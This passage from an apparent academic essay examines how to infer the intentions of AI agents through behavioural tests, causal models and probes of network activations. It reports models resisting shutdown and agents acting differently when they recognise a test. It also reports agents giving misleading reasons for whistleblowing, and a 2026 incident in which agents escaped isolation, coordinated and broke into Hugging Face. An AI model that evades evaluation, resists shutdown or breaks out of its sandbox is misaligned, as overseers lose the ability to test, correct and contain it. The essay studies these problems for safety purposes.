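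*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) gives three reasons why an agent that intends an event may not maximise its probability. The agent's training may have ended too early, it may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in a slightly different environment. The thesis also defines an agent as committed to an event if, from some point in the trace on, its quotient stays high whenever the event is still feasible and not yet almost certain. This resembles Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal, except that it depends on the actual probabilities rather than the agent's beliefs.

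### The bombers' scores

McMahan's two pilots hit the same military facility beside a children's hospital. Suppose the raid has a 0.95 chance of killing the children, no other available action is more dangerous to them, and staying at home would not kill them. For the event of the children's deaths, P_min is 0 and P_max is 0.95. Both pilots fly, so P_π is 0.95 for both. The scope of agency is 0.95 and the quotient is 1, which counts as evidence that both pilots intended to kill the children. This is the wrong result for the strategic bomber, who only foresaw their deaths.

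The quotient does little better when the pilots choose different targets, as in Bratman's version. If bombing the school would kill the children with probability 0.99 and bombing the factory next door would kill them with probability 0.9, Strategic Bomber's quotient is 0.9/0.99 = 0.91, still far above the threshold. The quotient measures how likely a policy makes an event, but not whether the event helps the agent achieve anything else. An end, a means and a nearly certain side effect can therefore all have a quotient close to 1.

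Likewise, a car whose only goal is to arrive quickly, and which ignores pedestrians, may drive almost as dangerously as one whose goal is to hit them. A high quotient therefore doesn't distinguish such recklessness from an intention to do harm.

An investigator could get closer to the distinction by comparing only policies that destroy the facility. If the only way to destroy it is to bomb it while the hospital beside it is occupied, P_max equals P_min, so the scope of agency is 0 and the method rightly gives no conclusion about either pilot. But suppose each pilot could wait until the staff have evacuated the hospital and be just as sure of destroying the facility. The deaths are then avoidable. The strategic bomber has every reason to wait, which would give him a quotient of 0, while the terror bomber would attack today and get a quotient of 1.

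This comparison works only if the strategic bomber has a harmless alternative that is no worse for his purpose. If he doesn't, the investigator has to know what each pilot would do in a different situation, and can find out by changing the situation and seeing whether each pilot adapts.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Most methods assume the agent chooses the best actions, apart from random errors. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can learn without knowing how rational the agent is.

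"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is the agent's reward function and p is its *planner*, a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. A pair fits an observed policy π if p(R) = π. The paper proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) fits π. The proof takes one line, because p can be a planner that returns π for every reward function.

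So Snoop, the robot that follows the screen with the patients' files from room to room, might want only to deliver medicine and be very bad at it. Moving the screen from the ward to the office distinguished Snoop from Courier because we assumed that both robots planned well. Without that assumption, observing them in more environments doesn't help, because one can describe everything a robot does in every possible building as a single large policy, and the theorem applies to that policy too.

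An observer might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and find that some absurd pairs are among the simplest:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| always follows π, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |
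| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 for anything else |

Any pair that fits π must contain enough information to produce π, so it can't be much simpler than π. Each pair in the table is π plus a few extra instructions, so it is nearly as simple as a fitting pair can be.

We also can't use simplicity to tell a goal from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), where −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, and the program for this second pair is only slightly longer than the program for the first. For example, a competent physician who wants his patients to recover behaves exactly like one who wants them to stay ill but always chooses the action that serves that goal worst.

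These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the results hold in any reasonable language. They only conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, mainly because a realistic planner has to specify many human biases and the strength of each.

Nobody seriously believes that a physician whose patients recover is trying to keep them ill and failing. But to rule this out, we need assumptions about how competent people are and what they tend to want, which Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions". They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about one another's goals and mistakes even though behaviour alone can't show what those are. Jurors rely on such assumptions when they infer a trader's purpose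 from his orders. Tschantz and colleagues make a very strong one, that the agent plans perfectly.

Later work has studied what happens when the assumption is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of how people choose are inaccurate in most applications. Researchers have tried to improve these models by adding human biases by hand or by learning the planner from data. The paper instead analyses how much inaccuracy each model can tolerate. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) determines exactly how ambiguous the reward remains under several popular models, and which errors in those models are harmless. It concludes that eliminating ambiguity and misspecification completely will never be realistic, except possibly in very narrow domains.

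Some ambiguity remains even if we rule out absurd planners. A physician who makes an unnecessary referral to his own practice may be competent and want money, or he may want to treat his patient but be too cautious to trust a clear X-ray. An auditor could check whether he also refers patients with clear X-rays to practices he doesn't own, as an overcautious physician probably would. But if only his practice has the new technique, there may be no such referrals to check.

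## Inferring intention by changing the situation

An auditor can also test the physician by changing his situation. Suppose the hospital starts paying his practice the usual fee for every patient, whether or not he sends it the record. A physician who wants both to treat the patient and to make money now gets the fee, worth 9 to him, either way. If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 9 + 12 = 21 to him, while sending the record first is worth 9 + 10.8 = 19.8, so he stops making unnecessary referrals. An overcautious physician still doubts his X-rays and keeps sending the records.

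The auditor makes one outcome certain and then checks whether the physician acts as before. If he stops, that outcome was among his reasons.

### If the children were going to die anyway

Suppose each of McMahan's two pilots values victory at 10, the children's deaths at −3 and the trouble of flying at −1. Both know that when the military facility explodes, it will destroy the children's hospital beside it. The terror bomber believes that the deaths will bring victory, and the strategic bomber believes that the loss of the facility will. Flying is worth 10 − 3 − 1 = 6 to each of them. The value of staying at home depends on what happens without them:

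| What happens anyway | Staying home, terror bomber | Staying home, strategic bomber |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 |
| the children die | 10 − 3 = 7 | −3 |
| the facility explodes and destroys the hospital | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |

If the children will die anyway, the terror bomber would rather stay at home, but the strategic bomber still prefers to fly. So only the terror bomber intends the deaths, although he dislikes them as much as the strategic bomber does. Both pilots intend to destroy the facility. The intention quotient gave both the same score.

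Guaranteeing the children's deaths has to leave the rest of the terror bomber's plan intact. If a gas leak killed them, the enemy might grieve without becoming afraid of further raids, and the bomber would still have a reason to fly. In a model, one can specify that the children die and that their deaths have the same effect on the enemy as in the original plan.

### Fixing outcomes in a causal model

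Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, made this idea precise. They use a causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable depends on the others. The agent has a probability for each way the world might work and a utility for each complete outcome. An agent that does *a* intends to affect a variable if some set of variables containing it meets two conditions:

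- If those variables took the values that *a* would give them, some alternative action would be at least as good as *a*.
- No smaller set of variables has this effect.

The definition uses a set of variables rather than one because an agent may have several reasons for acting. Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He values each of their deaths at 50 and prison at −200. If he thinks he has a 10% chance of going to prison, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb. The same is true of Sibella. If both were certain to die, doing nothing would be worth 100, so he would not plant it. Louis therefore intends both deaths. If he cared only about Rufus, making Rufus's death certain would be enough to stop him, and the second condition would exclude Sibella's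 death as a side effect.

The modeller chooses which alternatives to compare an action with, called the *reference set*. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him and either programme costs 1, so he picks the first, which is worth 8. If the five schools were going to open anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. If the reference set contains only the second programme, he intends only to help the schools. If it contains only doing nothing, he intends to help both, because neither five free schools nor four free clinics would be worth 8 to him on their own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest using the default action, or what society regards as the moral one, as the reference, and accept that people may disagree about the right model.

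The result depends on the choice of variables here, as it did for the planning test. In Thomson's loop case, the bystander intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death. If a single variable covers both, he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable suits a bystander who can't imagine the collision without the death. On that view, the modeller should divide up the situation as the agent does.

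Merging a means with an end can also hide an intention. Suppose a student values good grades at 10 and the job they will get her at 10, and studying lowers her utility by 1. If the grades were certain, the job would follow and she wouldn't study, so the grades alone explain her choice, and the definition implies that she doesn't intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a separate variable for her sense of accomplishment. The definition could miss an intention to harm in the same way. Suppose a pilot hates the children and values their deaths at 10, while the model gives the facility's destruction a value of 10 directly, with no variable for victory. Guaranteeing the explosion also guarantees the deaths, so he seems to intend only the explosion.

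### Which value the agent intends

An agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value the variable ends up with. A surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung, knowing the operation is dangerous, and the patient dies. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent intends a value only if it is the best value the agent considers possible.

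Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, show that this addition fails for a simple video recommender. Half of its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and it knows each user's preference. It can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and it earns 1 when a user watches. Users watch whatever matches their preference and anything addictive. Suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender more than anything else. Under the 2018 definition, the recommender intends this because it is the best outcome, even though it can't make anyone fall asleep. The definition also implies that it doesn't intend ordinary viewing, although ordinary viewing is the reason for everything it shows.

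Ward and colleagues avoid both results by fixing an outcome only in some circumstances. They call one complete way that the chance factors can turn out a *setting*, such as "the user prefers drama". Suppose an agent follows policy π. To check whether it intends what happens to a variable O in setting e, one proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a reference policy π̂ that the agent could have followed instead.
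2. Choose a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings for each variable in Y. The settings for O must include e.
3. Suppose that the agent follows π̂, but that in the chosen settings each variable in Y takes the value it would have had under π.
4. Compare the agent's expected utility U in the two cases:

   E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed]

5. Check that the inequality would fail with fewer variables or fewer settings.

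If some choice passes, the agent intends the outcome.

Suppose the recommender always shows addictive content, which earns a reward of 1 from every user who is awake. Always showing comedy would earn an average of 0.5 from these users, because only the comedy fans would watch. If the drama fans were going to watch anyway, showing comedy would also earn 1, so the recommender intends the drama fans to watch. The comedy fans' behaviour doesn't need to be fixed, because they would watch comedy in any case. By the same reasoning, a comparison with always showing drama shows that the recommender intends the comedy fans to watch. Sleeping users never belong to a minimal set of settings, because the recommender earns the same reward from them under every policy.

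The definition also gives the right answer in the surgeon's case. Withholding surgery would be as good as operating if the patient survived anyway in the settings where the operation would have worked. The settings where the patient dies aren't needed to make the two choices equally good, so the surgeon doesn't intend the death. Ward and colleagues also prove that whenever an agent intends an outcome, its decision causes that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An agent therefore can't intend anything it believes it can't influence.

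### Ruling out an intention from a graph

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway, but he would still have a reason if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends the payment and not the damage to the car. Lawyers sometimes say that a person "indirectly" intends an almost certain side effect, but Ward and colleagues leave out that broader notion, as double effect requires.

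One can draw Bob's situation as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect:

decision → insurance payment → Bob's utility

decision → car destroyed

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path leads from its decision through that outcome to its utility. No arrow leads from the car to Bob's utility, so the graph alone rules out that he intended to destroy it. But they show that such a path guarantees only that the agent intends the outcome under some choice of equations and probabilities for that graph. If Bob feels sorry for Alice, the car does affect his utility, and the graph no longer rules out the intention. The strategic bomber's graph can't rule out that he intended the children's deaths either, because he minds them and so they affect his utility.

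The same path is the test for what *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if its utility would change when that variable alone took the value that a different decision would have produced. The strategic bomber has such an incentive over the children's survival. If he could fly with the children left as they would be had he stayed at home, the raid would be worth 9 to him instead of 6, so he would use that control to save them. The incentive shows that he would value control over the children's survival, but not that he flies in order to affect it.

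Designers can use the graph before they have any logs of the system's behaviour. Everitt and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. The designers want it to match posts to each user's interests without polarising users to make their clicks easier to predict. The posts affect users' opinions, and the opinions affect the clicks, so the graph allows for an incentive to change people's opinions. If the designers instead reward the system for something that opinions don't affect, they remove this path and the possible intention to change opinions. This assumes that the system wants what the designers reward and believes the world works as the graph shows.

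### Watching whether the agent adapts

Nobody usually has a written account of what a trained network believes or wants. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that refers only to behaviour. They describe the agent by a function Γ, which gives the policy the agent adopts in each version of the situation. If M is the original situation, the agent behaviourally intends an outcome when

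Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with the outcome fixed)

and, as before, no smaller set of variables or settings would do.

Snoop, the robot that wants to see the patients' files, goes to the ward because the screen that shows them is there. A tester could show Snoop the files in the corridor before it sets off. If Snoop then stays in the corridor, its reason for going to the ward was to see the files. Courier still goes to the ward after being shown the files, but stays in the corridor if a nurse has already delivered the medicine. The tester needs to control the robots' surroundings and know what causes what there, but doesn't need to know either robot's goal in advance.

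Ward and colleagues prove that this definition agrees with the one based on beliefs and utility if two assumptions hold:

- The agent is *robustly optimal*, which means that it maximises its expected utility in every changed version of the situation.
- It keeps its original policy instead of an alternative only if the original is strictly better. When the two are tied, it switches.

To prove this, suppose the agent switches from π to π̂ when the outcome is fixed at the value π produces. Fixing it there doesn't change what π is worth, because π would have produced that outcome anyway. If the agent hadn't intended the outcome, π would still be worth more than π̂, and an optimal agent wouldn't have switched.

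Conversely, suppose the agent did intend the outcome. Then π̂ is at least as good as π once the outcome is fixed. If π̂ is better, an optimal agent gives up π. If the two are equally good, an optimal agent could choose either, so the second assumption is needed to make it switch. Snoop is in this position after it has seen the files, because going to the ward and staying in the corridor are then equally good for it.

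### Bad planners, habits and agents that recognise a test

A bad planner violates the first assumption, and the test can then err in both directions. If Snoop sees the files in the corridor but doesn't recognise that it has achieved its goal, it goes to the ward anyway and the tester wrongly clears it. If the display in the corridor confuses Courier so that it turns back, the tester wrongly concludes that Courier wanted to see the files. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural definition covers a very wide range of systems. It even seems to imply that a thermostat intends to warm the room, since it leaves the heating off when the sun has already warmed it. They think the definition fits a system better the more the system behaves like a rational agent. Without some assumption of rationality, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to this test too.

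An agent that acts from habit violates the assumptions in a different way. Suppose that after months of training with the screen in the ward, Snoop goes there automatically, even when it has already seen the files in the corridor. Snoop then violates the second assumption, and if the trip has a drawback, such as using up the battery, it violates the first as well. In either case, the tester finds no intention to see the files.

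That may be right about why Snoop moves today, but it leaves out how the habit arose. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers agents that learn which actions bring reward without learning to predict what those actions will do. It cites a definition that the psychologists Quillien and German tested on ordinary people, under which an agent intended a result if its attitude towards the result caused that result. Snoop's reward for seeing the files produced the habit, so under this definition Snoop may still intend to see them. The paper suggests a test based on disappointment, for agents that store an estimate of how much reward to expect. An observer would presumably have to read those estimates, so the test could not be run on behaviour alone.

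Suppose Snoop plans well and realises that someone has put the files in the corridor to test it. If it turns back, it will lose its access to the ward, so it delivers the medicine, as Courier would, and waits for another chance to look at files. Snoop is acting optimally in a world that includes the tester. But the tester's model leaves the tester out, and in that model Snoop's trip to the ward has no purpose, so the theorem doesn't apply. The tester has to make the guarantee obvious to the robot while hiding the reason for it. The AI company Anthropic similarly warns that the language models it audits may behave differently if they recognise that they are being evaluated.

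### The first demonstrations

Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to two kinds of system current at the time. One was a pair of agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to a coin at the end of the level. Earlier researchers had found that an agent trained on such levels ignored the coin if they moved it. Even with the coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the end. So getting the coin wasn't its reason for running there, although it got the coin every time it finished an ordinary level. The other agent, trained with coins in many places, took the coin in front of it instead of running to the end, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

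A full test would have to examine every set of variables that includes the coin, which Ward and colleagues consider infeasible. They showed only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent.

The other system was GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. The researchers changed its situation by adding a sentence to the prompt that fixed an outcome. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so it had intended to get the user to call. In a game, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It stopped steering the conversation once the user had said the word, but carried on if the user said "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the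 user to say "monkey", as a means to "banana".

These were sample conversations, and the researchers counted a reply as different if its meaning changed. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) later used the same definition to build benchmarks that check whether a model's intentions are consistent.

One of the GPT-4 cases shows how the test can go wrong. A user asked for a translation of a foreign-language text containing dangerous instructions, and GPT-4 supplied it. The researchers then held the outcome fixed by having the user add that they already knew how to do what the text described, and GPT-4 refused. Since its behaviour changed, the definition implies that it had intended to teach the user something dangerous.

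Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the text was about until the added sentence named it, much as the man in Chisholm's case didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle. If so, it didn't intend to teach the user anything dangerous. Or it may have understood the text from the start, and the explicit mention made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful, in which case the teaching may have been intentional. The added sentence was supposed to change one fact about the user, but it also changed either the model's beliefs or its goals, and we can't tell which from the replies.

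### From tested situations to new ones

A tester can't try every change to a situation, and some changes are too dangerous to try. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how far an observer can predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its behaviour in tested ones. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the agent maximises expected utility, that the observer can see how much utility each decision produces, and that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the tested environment are correct.

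In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two-fifths of the patients have a certain blood pressure, and for them B always works while A works half the time. The hospital wants to use the system on patients who take a second drug that gives them all that blood pressure.

Nothing changes for the two-fifths of patients who already had this blood pressure. They give B a lead of 0.2 over A, measured as a share of all patients. Nobody has seen what either treatment does to the other three-fifths at their new blood pressure. If the system believes that B would work for all of them and A for none, B leads overall by 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. If it believes the reverse, B trails by 0.4. Both beliefs fit everything the observers have seen, so the observers can't predict which treatment the system will choose.

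Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision. If a treatment either works or fails and there is no other information about the patient, their condition for ruling out A simplifies to

P(z and B works) + P(z and A fails) > 1

where z is the blood pressure that the drug produces. The first probability comes from tested patients who received B and the second from those who received A. In the example, the sum is only 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Neither probability can exceed the share of patients who already had that blood pressure, so the observer can rule out nothing unless that share is above one half.

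Tests in several environments narrow the range of possible beliefs. But if the system learns that something has changed and observers don't know how, they can't rule out any decision it might make. Observers can also infer only a range for the harm that the system foresees. If the usual treatment works for 60% of patients and the chosen one for 50%, a grounded system must believe that its choice leaves somewhere between 10% and 50% of patients worse off. Fairness is even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues say that a system intends to be fair if it would expect the same result for a patient had they belonged to a different group. They prove that behaviour can never show that a system intends to be unfair in this sense, or that it comes close to being fair.

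Their bounds weaken when the observer knows less about the agent's goal. Suppose that when a treatment works, the agent's own goal is satisfied at least 90% of the time. The agent could then rate B as much as 0.64 below A, instead of 0.4. If the observer knows nothing about how the goal relates to the measured result, behaviour in the tested environment doesn't constrain the agent's preference at all. A test of whether an agent intends a particular harm should therefore guarantee that harm, or a convincing imitation of it, rather than rely on how the agent responded to other changes.

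### Tests on language-model agents

Developers now run such tests on language models that act on computers, because the result affects what the developers do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* compares two explanations for a destructive action. A filter that blocks such actions until a user approves them should be enough if the model was confused, but a model that meant to subvert its instructions will find a way around the filter.

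*Model Incrimination* describes a method in which investigators read the model's written reasoning to form hypotheses about why it acted, then test them by changing the environment. A related post, *Why Did My Model Do That?*, calls such changes by far the most effective way to check a hypothesis, but also asks how an investigator can know what a change alters, which is the difficulty in the translation case. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* adds that if a test environment has a hidden flaw, the investigation will often uncover the flaw rather than the motive.

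*Why Did My Model Do That?* describes a scenario, built around an email about funding, in which the model Kimi K2.5 often blew the whistle and gave many reasons at once. Removing the ethical content from the scenario changed the model's behaviour more than any other edit did, although ethics wasn't the reason it cited most often. Its explanations were therefore a poor guide to what caused its behaviour.

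Removing part of a scenario shows what a model responds to, which isn't the same as what it is trying to bring about. Everitt and colleagues call the first a response incentive and the second an instrumental control incentive. The distinction matters in a dispute over why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes prevented its own shutdown in one environment. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reported that the resistance vanished when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, and the researchers concluded that the model had been misguidedly trying to finish its task. A commenter on the work preferred the explanation that the model sees staying on as useful but doesn't consider this a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction.

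The clearer instruction can't show whether a model resists shutdown to finish its task or to keep running, because a model with either reason might obey it. A better test could be to assure the model that another system will finish the task. A model that cares only about the task would then have no reason to resist, while one that wants to keep running still would. The wording would need care, because *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, found that resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared in the prompt.

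A language model's behaviour can change for reasons unrelated to its goals, which weakens the inference from changed behaviour to intention. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 features of 11 test environments and measured how often 23 language models did something unsanctioned. Six of the features were strategic, meaning roughly that they affect what the model stands to gain, and six were not. The two groups explained the models' behaviour about equally well, and strategic features became neither more nor less influential in more capable models. A robustly optimal agent, by contrast, would respond only to changes that affect its utility. So if a model's behaviour changes after an investigator guarantees an outcome, the cause may be an incidental feature of the new prompt. The investigator can check for this by making other edits of similar length and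 tone that don't guarantee the outcome.

Anthropic has automated this kind of experiment. Its system finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts, edits the prompts and measures the effect. It has run thousands of investigations. Each investigation also produces a written explanation, which is often compelling, but Anthropic treats only the measured effects as established.

To resolve the translation case, an investigator would need to measure a model's beliefs separately from its goals. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in simple grid worlds in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They used the agent's reports and internal activity to estimate what it believed, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each action. Changes in particular beliefs didn't consistently explain changes in the agent's preferred action.

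## Reading the plans of trained networks and language models

Okcu and colleagues looked inside their agents because choices alone don't separate what an agent believes from what it wants. In a belief-desire-intention program, an inspector can look up the intentions by name, but a trained neural network has no such entry. It has weights, which are numbers adjusted by training, and activations, which are numbers it computes from each new input. Something among the activations can stand in for a stored intention only if an observer can read it and it drives what the agent does. The second condition is needed because a network can contain information it never uses.

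### Finding a plan in a Sokoban network

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. One careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used 8-by-8 boards with four boxes and four targets.

The network in this study learned to play by trial and error over 250 million steps, without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and it updates the layers three times before each move.

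Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in this network might consist of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never.

To look for these facts, they trained *linear probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that takes the 32 numbers for a square, computes a weighted sum for each possible value and picks the value with the highest sum. It has only 160 weights, so it can do little of the puzzle-solving itself. They trained the probes on 3,000 games, taking the correct values from what the player went on to do. In 1,000 further games, the probes did far better than similar probes that saw only the board.

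Across the whole board, the decoded values usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch the network extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replace a blocked route with a longer one. When they made the player stand still for the first five steps, the decoded plan predicted the player's later moves better.

### Editing the plan

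To find out whether the plan drives the moves, Bush and colleagues changed it. For each value k, a probe has a vector w_k of 32 weights. Adding this vector to the activations g at a square pushes the network towards representing that value there:

g′ = g + w_k

They built levels with a short route and a long one, for the player in one type of level and for a box in the other. Without edits, the network took the short route. They added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They tested 200 levels of each type, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. An edit succeeded only if the player solved the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with vectors from untrained probes.

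| Layer edited | Player's route, trained probes | Player's route, untrained probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes gave very uneven results, so their averages are rough. But the gap is wide in most rows, which is good evidence that the decoded plan drives the player's moves.

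A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. If the network were also pursuing something they hadn't thought of, these probes would not find it.

### Foreseen or aimed at

Suppose the hospital robots Courier and Snoop were trained networks. A probe for "the robot will go to the ward" would give the same answer for both. A probe for "the robot will see the patients' files" might too, because Courier may foresee that the screen will come into view. The Sokoban probes decode what the player will do and where the boxes will go, but not which of these events the player is aiming at. Similarly, an investigator who decoded the children's deaths from both bombers' plans could not use that finding to tell the pilots apart.

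The investigator might be able to tell Snoop from Courier by editing what the network represents about the outcome, instead of its planned route. If the edit makes the network represent the files as already seen, Snoop should give up its trip to the ward, while Courier should still go. This applies the behavioural test of guaranteeing an outcome to the agent's internal representations. Nobody has to stage anything in the corridor, so there is less for the robot to recognise as a test. But the investigator needs an edit that changes only this one belief. Bush and colleagues' edits changed planned moves, so they don't show whether such an edit is possible.

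### A key with and without a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model sees a map of a maze as text and chooses one move at a time. One of their behavioural tests comes close to the distinction between a means and a side effect:

| Maze | What the key does | How often the model picked it up |
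|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way to the goal | opens the door | 100% |
| There is no door | nothing | 17% |
| Two equally short routes lead to the goal, one of them past a key | nothing | 67.3% |

In the first maze, fetching the key is a means to reaching the goal. In the second it is pointless, yet 75% of the model's wrong moves were towards the key. In the third, an indifferent agent would presumably choose each route about half the time. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

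The logs of the first and third mazes both show the agent picking up a key and reaching the goal. Comparing the mazes shows that the key attracts the model on average, but not whether the model took a particular route to get the key or just came across it.

The researchers then examined the model's activations, but in mazes without keys. They trained probes to reconstruct the maze as the model represents it. The best probes, which combined activations non-linearly, identified around 70% of the squares correctly. They placed the model and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls.

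This reconstruction might help with an agent that plans sensibly from false beliefs, like the physician who misreads an X-ray. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. But in an open maze, two of the four possible moves are often right, so some of these errors would look right by chance even in a badly mistaken reconstruction. The model's moves fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one at every maze size, though the difference was tiny in the largest mazes. Arghal and colleagues think this happened because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. When they allowed several candidate squares, the reconstruction fitted the moves better than the real maze did, but more candidates also make it easier to justify any move.

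They also tried to decode the model's next ten moves. Before the model had written out its reasoning, their best probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but plans of five or more moves became harder to decode. An inspector may therefore learn more about the model's longer plans by probing it before it reasons.

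It is not yet known whether these representations drive the moves. In preliminary tests, Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from a maze in which the model or the goal was in a different place. The model's choices changed only when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, either at the text of the map or just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a map is close to giving it a different map, so this result is little evidence about whether the model acts on a plan.

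Neither study therefore shows that a probe can tell a means from a side effect. The maze experiments with keys come closest, but their evidence came from changing the maze rather than from a probe.

### Reasoning in words

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they act. This text, called a *chain of thought*, often includes a goal, a comparison of options and reasons. It looks like the written plan that a checker for double effect needs, and unlike the output of a Sokoban probe, it can contain the words "in order to". It also has some influence on the model's later words and actions, because the model generates them from a context that includes it.

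Unlike a belief-desire-intention program, a language model can write down one plan and follow another. The text it writes may leave out what caused its behaviour, and Kimi K2.5's stated reasons for whistleblowing were a poor guide to the actual causes.

Some researchers at AI companies expect a model's written reasoning to become less useful as evidence. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), all at Google DeepMind, consider it sound to use current models' written reasoning to label their behaviour, but warn that this may not be a complete solution for future models. One reason to worry is that a developer who rewarded a model in training for innocent-looking reasoning might get the reasoning without the innocent purpose.

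### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators had to rely on written reasoning to explain a real attack. AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the *flag*, as proof. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

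METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the automatic scorer, rather than to steal the answers. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' raw reasoning.

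In both explanations, the act is the break-in and the end is a passing score. As with the two bombers, the explanations differ in the step between the act and the end.

Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and one agent later confirmed the method against a real flag. Many agents were also confident that their own task was impossible. By one estimate that METR cites, 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, so those tasks had no proper solution to steal. The situation resembles a test in which an investigator guarantees an outcome. The agents could already produce the flags and attacked anyway, so getting the flags wasn't their reason.

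The agents had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would read each agent's transcript and reject any flag the agent hadn't obtained in the intended way, so they expected it to reject the flags they had. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented this check, and the agents could have passed by submitting those flags. An auditor who applied Tschantz and colleagues' method with a correct model of the test would therefore find that the attack served no purpose. The attack makes sense only given the agents' false belief about the scorer, which the investigators found in the agents' messages and reasoning.

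They also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for new arrivals. An agent could have several reasons:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
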